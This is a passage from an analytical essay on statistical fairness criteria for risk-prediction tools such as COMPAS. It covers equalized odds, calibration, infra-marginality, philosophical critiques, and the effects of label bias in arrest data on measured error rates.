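This result is consistent with the earlier theorems because it works by making base rates equal, which is one of their exceptions. It assumes that people understand the rule, can change the relevant behaviour before the algorithm classifies them, and want the favourable decision whether or not it is accurate. The paper names tax compliance and benefit eligibility as suitable settings, and excludes facts that incentives cannot change, such as a past criminal record or a medical diagnosis. Pretrial detention is a poor fit because the court wants to predict a new arrest, which would happen after the decision. The agency must also be free to attach different consequences to the same decision. There is familiar precedent for scaling fines to income, but scaling them to race would be much harder to defend.

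Behavioural responses can also change which rule is best for safety. According to the same paper, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that when people respond to the rule, and the evidence about their behaviour is equally informative in every group, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates. The compliance condition above suggests why. The incentive to obey the law depends on the difference between the true and false positive rates, and if the evidence has the same distribution in each group, the same cutoff maximizes that difference in every group, whatever the base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' rule instead combines the evidence with the base rate, so it requires less evidence to detain someone from a group with more crime. Innocent members of that group are then more likely to be detained, so they gain less by obeying the law. The deterrence argument for equal error rates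 is weaker if the evidence differs between groups, as it would if police patrolled one group's neighbourhoods more heavily and recorded more of the same behaviour there.

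## What unequal error rates show about discrimination

A calibrated score will usually have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that anyone discriminated. Hardt and colleagues pointed out a further limit in their 2016 paper. They call their two criteria "oblivious", meaning that whether a predictor meets them depends only on the labels, the groups and the predictor's outputs, not on which features the model uses, what those features mean or how people came to have them. Demographic parity, predictive parity and calibration are also oblivious.

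### Two scores with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that use race very differently but have exactly the same statistics, to show what an oblivious test can miss. In a lending version of each scenario, two groups of equal size are coded A = 1 and A = −1, and people either repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = −1). In both, 88 per cent of the group with A = 1 would repay, compared with 12 per cent of the other group.

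In the proxy scenario, the lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a feature such as the languages spoken at home, which reveals the person's group and has no other connection with repayment. The other is a record of financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise and depends on group only through Y. The most accurate score adds the two together:

R* = A + X₂.

An applicant with A = 1 therefore scores 2 points more than an applicant from the other group with the same financial record. Most people would call this racial profiling.

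In the wealth scenario, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth, X₃, which is higher on average in the group with A = 1. Wealth alone determines the chance of repayment:

Pr(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ).

The most accurate score is now simply R* = X₃, and two applicants with the same wealth get the same score whatever their race.

The table shows what happens if the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, first with R* and then with a corrected score, R* − A, which satisfies equalized odds.

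| Score | True positive rate (A = 1 / A = −1) | False positive rate (A = 1 / A = −1) | Meaning in the proxy scenario | Meaning in the wealth scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* | 97.7% / 50% | 50% / 2.3% | Adds points for race | Uses wealth alone |
| R* − A | 84.1% / 84.1% | 15.9% / 15.9% | Uses the financial record alone | Requires more wealth from one race |

The error rates are the same in both scenarios because group membership cancels out of one calculation. In the proxy scenario, people in group a with label y have scores normally distributed around a + y. Combining this with the base rates by Bayes' rule gives

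Pr(Y = 1 | R* = r, A = a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ʳ),

which does not contain a. It is the same formula that links wealth to repayment in the other scenario. Hardt and colleagues also chose the distribution of wealth in each group to match the distribution of R*. Labels, groups and scores then have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any test based on those three things must give the same result.

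An auditor cannot tell the scenarios apart by checking calibration either, because R* is calibrated in both, including the one where it adds points for race. Even the full set of features would not help an auditor who saw them only as columns of numbers, since X₃ = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is the language feature, fits the data in both cases. The auditor has to know which column records language, which records wealth, and what causes what.

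This is why Hardt and colleagues treat a violation only as a reason for scrutiny. They believe a concern about fairness cannot be resolved without substantial investigation of the field in question. In the wealth scenario, that investigation might well extend beyond the score. An investigator who learned that one group was poorer because banks had refused it mortgages for decades could reasonably object to a score based on wealth, even though the score ignores race.

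Hardt and colleagues are also willing to defend the correction in the wealth scenario, as a sort of affirmative action, because the score is more strongly correlated with race than repayment is. With the numbers above, the correlations are 0.83 for the score and 0.76 for repayment. As in the credit study, they want the lender to bear the cost of imperfect prediction, an aim that does not depend on anyone having discriminated.

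### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates can also differ when a court uses no proxy, knows every defendant's risk exactly and applies one threshold to all. Suppose it flags everyone with at least a 50 per cent risk of a new arrest. Two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, each have 100 defendants with a 60 per cent risk and 100 with a 20 per cent risk. In each neighbourhood, the court flags the 100 riskier defendants, and 40 of them are not arrested again. Of the 100 it does not flag, 80 are not arrested again either, so the false positive rate in both neighbourhoods is 40 out of 120, or 33 per cent.

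Now suppose police in Westside start arresting people for trivial offences, which brings in 100 more defendants with a 5 per cent risk. The court flags none of them, and 95 are not arrested again. Westside's false positive rate falls to 40 out of 215, or 19 per cent, although the court treats each of the original defendants as before. To make the rates equal again, the court would have to flag about 40 of the Westside defendants with a 20 per cent risk, or stop flagging about 44 of the Eastside defendants with a 60 per cent risk. Police could also improve a neighbourhood's false positive rate by arresting more harmless people there, which is a problem for anyone who uses the rate as a target.

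This problem is called infra-marginality. Marginal cases, the people close to the threshold, show where a decision-maker has set it. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it also reflects how many easy cases each group contains. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, traces the idea to Ian Ayres's 2002 work on police practices.

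A more direct test would compare the marginal cases. On the view that Hedden attributes to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, the least suspicious Black person whom an algorithm flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Both neighbourhoods pass this test. Hedden acknowledges that the test is hard to apply in practice, because people disagree about which features should count towards suspicion and therefore about who is marginal. If the court's estimates were too high for one group, applying a single threshold to them would hold that group to a harsher standard. Infra-marginality can produce a gap in error rates without discrimination, but someone still has to check whether it explains the gap for a particular tool.

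### Coins, rooms and class sections

Hedden uses a similar case to argue that almost no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden therefore needs an algorithm that everyone would accept as fair.

Hedden's example of a fair algorithm predicts coin tosses. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and the label is neither a proxy for the room nor an effect of it. No other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.

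In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the tosses come out exactly in proportion to the labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
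| Share of people with a "heads" prediction | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The algorithm violates equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Its predictions are less accurate for the people in Room B because their coins all have a probability of heads close to 0.5.

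The obvious objection is that rooms differ from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and the room did not influence their coins. Hedden accepts this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. He also gives a version without coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts reoffending or loan default and people then go into rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if an unjust society gave people the features the algorithm uses.

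Long makes a related case against equal false positive rates in particular, using the grades of students in two sections of a class. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If unequal false positive rates made a procedure unfair to one group, its members would have some reason to prefer being treated as members of the other group.
2. When the same standard applies to everyone, a person treated as a member of the other group would get the same result.
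3. So nobody has such a reason, and the unequal rates are not unfair in themselves.

A student would get the same grade for the same work in either section, even if the sections had different error rates. Equalizing those rates would mean grading the sections by different standards, which seems unfair to students.

Both arguments are persuasive about the procedure they describe but less so about race, because Long's second premise holds a person's record fixed. A Black defendant gains nothing if a clerk changes the race listed in the file, because the software never reads that entry. But the same defendant might have gained a great deal from growing up white in a city where police stop white teenagers less often, because the rest of the file would then be different. The arguments show that applying a single standard to people's existing records can be fair, but they don't settle whether those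 records are fair.

A group's false positive rate is the share of its innocent members who are flagged, which can differ from the chance each of them faces. In Eastside the rate is 33 per cent, but the court flags every innocent person with a 60 per cent risk and no innocent person with a 20 per cent risk. Equalising the rates across groups would therefore not ensure that all innocent people face the same chance of a wrongful flag. Long accepts, however, that false positive rates can matter indirectly.

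### Replies to the coin case

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues criticize the comparison with coins in a paper that one of them summarizes in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023). They distinguish predictions based on facts about one individual from predictions based on data about similar people. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant gets a high risk score because other people with a similar record reoffended. Fairness might therefore require criteria for risk scores that it does not require for coins. The distinction is real, but Hedden's version with reoffending and random rooms also allows predictions based on other people's data. To refute that version, a critic would have to explain why the people in one of those rooms have a complaint.

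Another defence changes what counts as an error. On this view, a flag is wrong only if the person's true risk was below the threshold when the court decided, whatever happened later. Someone with a 60 per cent risk who happens not to reoffend is then not a false positive. The coin algorithm makes no errors of this kind in either room, so it satisfies the revised version of equalized odds. Errors arise only when the evidence about a person's risk is misleading, which may happen more often for disadvantaged people, for example if a tool treats unemployment as a sign of danger in a district with few jobs. This version is easier to defend as a principle of fairness. However, the main practical attraction of the original was that an agency could check it by counting cases, and it cannot do that here because nobody can observe true risks.

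Calibration, the one criterion that Hedden retains, also has critics. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration can also require a decision-maker to use group membership. Hedden gives the example of unlabelled coins, where everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 per cent chance. Only a score based on the room is calibrated. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would rather give up blindness.

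### Error rates as a reason to investigate

The lawyer Deborah Hellman makes a more modest claim in the best-developed defence of error rates, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020). She starts by distinguishing belief from action. Predictive parity concerns how much a judge should believe a flag when the defendant's race is unknown. Fairness mostly concerns what people do, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on the evidence. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks infection very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

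Hellman then argues that a standard of proof can be stated as either a level of confidence or a ratio of errors. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone used a ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a bare probability of guilt for Black defendants, everyone would recognize this as racial discrimination. Hellman contends that using a different error ratio for each race is also discrimination. She therefore divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate for each race, and calls equality between the results "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's Broward County data, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks as if wrongly flagging a white person counted as a much worse mistake than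 wrongly flagging a Black person.

Hellman qualifies this, because the same level of confidence can produce different error ratios in different populations. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, far more than ten people should go free for each one convicted. Infra-marginality therefore affects her measure as it does the others. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios are not unfair in themselves and that they cannot directly show that a tool weighs errors differently by race.

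She argues that unequal error rates are still useful as a warning, for two reasons. First, the data may be wrong in a way that harms a group with a history of mistreatment. Better data cost money, and a large disparity in errors is a reason to spend it. Second, the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the tool then carries into a new setting. She calls this "compounding injustice". If Black pupils left school early because their schools were bad, a tool that counts early leaving as a risk factor makes that past unfairness a reason to treat them worse again. A parole board does something similar when it holds childhood abuse against a prisoner, even if victims of abuse really are more likely to reoffend.

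This defence is sound, but it gives the error rates a fairly small role. Where base rates differ, we should expect almost any imperfect tool to produce some gap in error rates, so finding one adds little evidence that the data are wrong. The reasons to suspect the data come mainly from history, and they would apply to the difference in base rates even if nobody had calculated an error ratio. The calculation adds an estimate of how many people bear the consequences, which is a good reason to examine the records more closely.

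Hellman also rejects legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal to ask whether a tool does a minority group more good than harm overall, counting the crimes it prevents against members of that group. Her counterexample is an exam in which an A is about equally reliable for women and men, but 22 of 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. These mistakes might help unprepared men who never took the exam, by reducing competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example counts against using benefits to outsiders to excuse unfairness between the people a tool scores. It is a weaker objection to Huq's broader question of whether the tool is good policy, because a government is responsible to potential victims as well as defendants.

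### Changing what follows from a score

Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that adjusting the predictor may be the wrong remedy if the disparity begins with the base rates. She argues that any prediction based on the past, whether by a person or a computer, will project past racial inequalities into the future. If offending rates really do differ, equalizing the outputs hides the difference without changing the conditions behind it, and makes the scores less accurate predictors of risk. Mayson would instead change the response to high risk. As Hellman reports, Mayson argues that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would be less of a concern if a high score led to support and opportunities instead of jail.

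Hedden makes a similar point with an analogy. A charge for driving in a city at rush hour reduces traffic but burdens poor commuters more. A government could exempt them, which would complicate the scheme, or keep the charge and cut their income tax, so the charge itself does not have to solve both problems.

Hellman agrees with Mayson in principle but expects the approach to be politically difficult, and notes that lending and hiring would need different solutions. Hedden also accepts that separate remedies may be unavailable. A company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax code, and a county cannot rewrite national policy. In such cases, he thinks there can be good reason to modify an algorithm or stop using it, even if it is fair in itself. The argument against equalizing outputs is therefore stronger for a legislature that can fund services or change the rules on detention than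 for a local court that controls little except its threshold.

### What "equal opportunity" leaves out

The name "equal opportunity" recalls an older debate in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished a formal version, in which careers are open to anyone with the right talents, from "fair equality of opportunity". Under the fair version, people with the same native talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. The fair version also applies before selection, because a child's schooling affects which talents develop.

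John Roemer's *Equality of Opportunity* (1998) separates circumstances, for which people are not responsible, from effort, for which they are. People who share the same circumstances form a type. Because circumstances also affect how hard people try, Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their own type. Opportunity is equal when people of the same rank do equally well in every type. Since no policy is likely to achieve this exactly, he recommends the one that maximizes

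the average, over all ranks p, of minₜ v(t, p),

where v(t, p) is how well people of type t and rank p do. At each rank, the policy counts only the result of the worst-off type.

Like these two theories, the criterion of Hardt and colleagues picks out something that can justify unequal results, and requires that people who are alike in that respect have the same prospects whatever their social group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari state this idea as a general principle for decisions based on predictions, which they call "fair equality of chances". Their principle leads to equalized odds if the later outcome Y justifies a decision, and to a different criterion if something else does, such as effort. The choice between statistical criteria therefore depends on a moral judgement about what makes people deserve different treatment.

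Unlike Rawls's and Roemer's accounts, equal opportunity in the 2016 sense takes Y as given. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with rich parents would repay a loan, compared with 50 per cent of people with poor parents, entirely because rich parents help out when money is short. A lender with a perfect predictor lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, which satisfies equal opportunity exactly. Suppose also that we rank each group by how carefully its members manage money, and that the most careful are the ones who repay. People between the 20th and 50th percentiles have made the same relative effort in both groups, but only those with rich parents get loans. Under Roemer's theory, this is unequal opportunity. Lending to those with poor parents anyway might only push them into default, so a better remedy would probably be outside the lender's control, such as a public grant.

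Unequal chances to qualify can also arise within a racial group. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes a law school that admits applicants who have passed a pre-law course. The applicants were randomly assigned to two high schools, and only one offers the course. Both schools are perfectly integrated, so comparing admissions by race would not reveal that pupils at one school had no chance to qualify. The example is aimed at a different criterion, but it also applies to error rates.

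The theories also have different subjects. Rawls wrote about access to jobs and offices, for which people compete, whereas nobody competes to stay out of jail before trial. Calling equal false positive rates in detention "equal opportunity" stretches the term, and a defendant's claim not to be detained without good reason does not depend on how the court treats anyone else. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. He recommends focusing less on prediction errors and more on how automated decisions affect people's welfare between and within groups. For pretrial detention, that would mean finding out who loses a job or a home after being flagged, as well as whether the flag was correct.

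## When the label records arrest instead of offending

To judge whether a flag was correct, an auditor has to know what the person did next, and no court has a full record of that. Police records show only new arrests. The error rates in the COMPAS dispute therefore count a defendant who reoffended but was not arrested as someone who did not reoffend.

A predictor can appear fair when tested against arrest records and still be unfair. Suppose that 50 of the 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that police catch 40 of them in one neighbourhood and 20 in the other. A predictor that flagged all the defendants who were later arrested, and only them, would have no recorded errors, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would flag 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and only 40 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates would also differ, at 40 and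 20 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent in both. This is label bias, a gap between the recorded label and the outcome of interest that differs between groups.

### Which offences lead to an arrest

The evidence of label bias is strongest for drug offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Part of the reason may be where police patrol. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same.

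Researchers who test risk tools often count only arrests for violent crime, because police have less choice over these arrests. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined how well this works by calculating how many of almost 3.5 million violent incidents reported by police led to an arrest. The reports covered 16 states between 2007 and 2016, and each incident had one victim and one offender.

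| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, unlike drugs, white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Much of this disparity comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the figures were 54 and 57 per cent. Police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 points.

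Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot show which explanation is right. They also cannot isolate the effect of an offender's race, because the estimated effect changed in size and even sign depending on which incidents the researchers included. The figures also leave out unreported crimes and count wrongful arrests as solved cases.

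No single correction factor will fix an arrest label. Counting drug arrests probably overstates Black reoffending relative to white reoffending, while counting robbery arrests probably understates it. ProPublica's label for COMPAS covered new arrests of many kinds, and most arrests in such data are for lower-level offences. Restricting the label to violent crime excludes drug arrests, but the chance that an offence leads to arrest still varies widely by place and type of offence. A tool trained on arrests would badly underestimate reoffending by rapists, since only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest.

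### Missed court dates and flight

Many pretrial tools also predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Officials often call this "flight risk", and preventing flight is one of the few reasons American law allows detention before trial. But *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that the label usually covers every missed appearance, whether or not the defendant was trying to escape the case. In surveys, people say they missed court because of work, transport or scheduling problems. These problems are more common among poorer people and vary with race.

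A yes-or-no label also ignores how many hearings someone attended. A defendant who attends nine hearings and misses the tenth because a bus is late gets the same label as one who leaves the state. A court that equalized error rates on this label could still detain more people from one group because their transport is unreliable. Bao and colleagues add that the label doesn't show what might help people attend, such as text message reminders, help with travel or free childcare at court.

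### More features, worse predictions

Collecting more features, as Hardt and colleagues advise, can make a model worse at predicting offending when its label is biased. Suppose two defendants have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so may be less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be rearrested, because their neighbourhood is still heavily policed. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise their score if neighbourhood is one of its features.

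Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose that a developer drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the recorded label (arrest) and the true outcome (offending) have opposite signs. They prove that dropping it improves predictions of the true outcome, provided the feature enters the model linearly. The developer can check the correlation with arrest in the data but has to make an assumption about the correlation with offending.

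The paper illustrates the rule with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so offending was simulated under a range of assumptions. Adding neighbourhood to age and past arrests made the predictions worse when people from heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. It improved the predictions when those people were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend.

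Their medical example is more persuasive because it also measures the outcome that matters. American health systems have chosen patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, which understates the needs of Black patients because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, one using only current health and the other adding past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

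### Bounds on the true error rates

A court cannot run the same test, because it has no measure of offending to compare with arrests. It can still ask how far the true error rates could be from the recorded ones. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova worked this out with a sensitivity analysis, which varies an unknown quantity to see how much the conclusions depend on it.

Let Y* be the true outcome, with Y* = 1 if the person reoffended. A hidden reoffender has Y* = 1 but Y = 0. The unknown α is the share of the whole group who are hidden reoffenders. It is the sum of α₁, the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders with a flag, and α₀, the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders without one. The analysis assumes that nobody is arrested without having offended.

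The recorded data give four shares of the group:

- p₁₁, people with a new arrest and a flag
- p₁₀, people with a new arrest and no flag
- p₀₁, people with no new arrest and a flag
- p₀₀, people with no new arrest and no flag

Correcting the label moves the hidden reoffenders from the people counted as Y = 0 to those counted as Y = 1. The true rates are then

true false positive rate = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

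true false negative rate = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α).

Nobody knows how α divides between α₁ and α₀. Putting all the hidden reoffenders among the flagged people and then all among the unflagged gives the lowest and highest possible values:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α).

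The share of flagged people who truly reoffend lies between the recorded figure, p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁), and (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁). These limits are narrower if α exceeds the number of flagged people with no new arrest or the number of unflagged people with no new arrest.

In group 2 of the invented example, the recorded false positive rate was 10.3 per cent and the recorded false negative rate 44 per cent. If α is 0.05, then 50 of the group's 1,000 members are hidden reoffenders, and police missed one in seven of the 350 people who reoffended.

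| Hidden reoffenders with a flag | True false positive rate | True false negative rate | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 3.4% | 37.7% | 90.8% |
| 28 | 6.8% | 44.0% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| None | 11.1% | 52.0% | 70.0% |

The actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 3.4 to 11.1 per cent, and the actual false negative rate anywhere from 37.7 to 52 per cent. The row with 28 is the middle case, in which the police missed a random sample of reoffenders. The tool flagged 56 per cent of the people with a new arrest, and 28 is 56 per cent of 50. The false negative rate stays at 44 per cent, but the false positive rate falls by a third because some of the people counted as false positives had reoffended.

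Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, but arrest data alone cannot rule them out. An agency could narrow the range with outside evidence about who escapes arrest, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending.

### COMPAS if true offending rates were equal

One common defence of COMPAS is that its unequal error rates follow from unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if the difference in base rates came entirely from the label. They assumed that the arrest records of Black defendants were correct and that white defendants included enough hidden reoffenders to raise their base rate from 39 to 51 per cent. This requires α = 0.12, so about a quarter of white reoffenders would have escaped arrest. The same figures can also describe a case where both groups have hidden reoffenders but white defendants have more.

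The error rates would still be unequal. With ProPublica's counts, the bounds put the true false positive rate for white defendants between 5 and 29 per cent, below the 44.9 per cent for Black defendants. The true false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37 and 60 per cent, above the 28.0 per cent for Black defendants. No split of the hidden reoffenders between flagged and unflagged closes either gap, and most splits widen at least one. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates only if it flagged more than 52 per cent.

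Northpointe's defence would also be less convincing. If police missed white reoffenders at random, about 77 per cent of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants, so a flag would be weaker evidence of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white one. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would also fail a standard statistical test of calibration if just 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being arrested.

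Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues used records from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to build a tool that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the tool could already have been calibrated, and correcting it would have been a mistake.

The analysis shows that unequal base rates in arrests are a weak justification for unequal error rates, because the error rates could remain unequal even if the true base rates were the same. It does not show that COMPAS was worse than it looked. Equal offending rates are an assumption, and for robbery and assault the arrest figures suggest that more of the hidden reoffenders would be Black.

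### Post-processing with hidden reoffenders

Equalizing the recorded rates does not solve this problem. In the invented example, post-processing gave both groups a false positive rate of 27.6 per cent and a false negative rate of 35.5 per cent. If 50 reoffenders in group 2 escaped arrest at random and none in group 1 did, group 2's actual false positive rate is 24.8 per cent. Group 1's rate is still nearly 3 points higher, although an audit of the arrest data would find no gap.

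If only one group has hidden reoffenders, a useful predictor with exactly equalized odds on arrests cannot also have exactly equalized odds on offending. Group 2's false positive rate is the same for offending as for arrests only if the tool flags hidden reoffenders at that rate, 27.6 per cent, and its false negative rate is the same only if the tool flags them at the true positive rate, 64.5 per cent. Both conditions can hold only if the two rates are equal, and then the tool is no better than guessing.

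Approximate equality is still possible, and Fogliato and colleagues tested how close four classifiers might come to it on the COMPAS records. One was a logistic regression with the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues, and another used the constrained training of Donini, Oneto and colleagues. The other two, an ordinary logistic regression and COMPAS itself with a flag for scores above 6, had no fairness constraint. Each classifier flagged about 30 per cent of defendants.

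For the two unconstrained classifiers, no arrangement of hidden reoffenders among white defendants could produce parity on the true outcomes at any α up to 0.2. For the two constrained classifiers, parity became possible once α passed 0.08. At α = 0.12, the classifier with constrained training came close to parity if it flagged a third of the hidden reoffenders. This is some evidence that equalizing rates on a biased label is better than doing nothing. But it shows only that some arrangement would produce parity, and the hidden reoffenders may not be arranged that way.

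Fogliato and colleagues state that both classifiers satisfied "equal opportunity" on rearrest, but they do not name the rate that was equalized, and they label the post-processing method as equalized odds. Since they code a new arrest as Y = 1, they probably mean the true positive rate, whereas equal opportunity in detention concerns the false positive rate. The test is therefore encouraging about the constraints in general, but it is not clear evidence for the version of equal opportunity that suits detention.

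### When a constraint undoes the bias

In theory, a fairness constraint can sometimes remove the effect of a biased label completely. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider a decision that people want, such as a job offer, so Y = 1 now means that an applicant would do well. The records for the advantaged group are correct, but a prejudiced manager has recorded some good workers in the disadvantaged group as bad.

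Suppose the best possible rule selects half of each group, and 80 per cent of the people it selects would do well. If the manager has marked down half the good workers in the disadvantaged group, only 40 per cent of the people the rule selects from that group have a good record. Ordinary training would then reject the whole group, because rejecting everyone in it produces fewer recorded errors.

Under an equal opportunity constraint, a developer who rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group gives it a true positive rate of zero, and so must also reject everyone in the advantaged group. For every 100 people in each group whom the best rule would have selected, this adds 60 recorded errors in the advantaged group and removes only 20 in the disadvantaged one. Rejecting everyone therefore reduces the total number of recorded errors only if the disadvantaged group makes up more than three-quarters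 of the data. Otherwise, the rule with the fewest recorded errors under the constraint is also the best rule for the true outcomes.

In the general version, r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of the group's good workers whom the manager has marked down. Records may also be missing. Of the disadvantaged group's records, β₁ is the share of good workers' records that remain in the data and β₀ the share of bad workers' records. Training under the constraint finds the best rule if

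(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

If the first condition fails, the constrained developer does best on the biased data by rejecting everyone. If the second fails, the developer does best by accepting everyone. Both conditions hold, no matter how severe the bias is, when the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people.

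The method works because the manager's mistakes are random, so the good workers who keep their good records are a representative sample of all the group's good workers. The best rule therefore has the same true positive rate on the biased data as on the true data. For the same reason, the false negative rate did not change in the earlier case with 28 flagged hidden reoffenders.

Equalized odds fails here because wrong records change the false positive rate. When the best rule selects good workers with bad records, they count as false positives, so the rule appears to violate equalized odds and the constraint excludes it. Equalized odds succeeds if some records are missing but none are wrong. Demographic parity can fail even then. For example, if half of the good workers' records are missing and the best rule is perfect, it selects a third of the disadvantaged group in the data instead of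 half.

Blum and Stangl make strong assumptions. The best rule must select the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, with errors unrelated to people's features. The base rates are then equal, so fairness and accuracy do not conflict on the true data. The manager's mistakes must also be unrelated to features, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relaxed some of these assumptions. They proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and that the best rule's error rate can vary from person to person. They also extended the result to any type of data and model, as long as the best rule is fair and robust and the bias meets similar conditions.

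The theory therefore helps an agency that already has good reason to believe the groups are equally qualified, but it cannot provide that reason. If true base rates differ, or if errors in the labels depend on features, the constraint may move the learned rule away from the best one. Errors in arrest labels probably do depend on features, since whether police catch someone depends on the neighbourhood and the offence.

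In detention decisions, the people who merit the favourable decision, release, are those who would not reoffend, so a mistake like the manager's would be an arrest of someone who did nothing. If police make such arrests at random within one group, and the other assumptions hold, equal false positive rates are the right constraint. Undetected reoffending is the opposite mistake. When it happens at random, it leaves the false negative rate accurate but distorts the false positive rate, which equal opportunity would equalize in detention.

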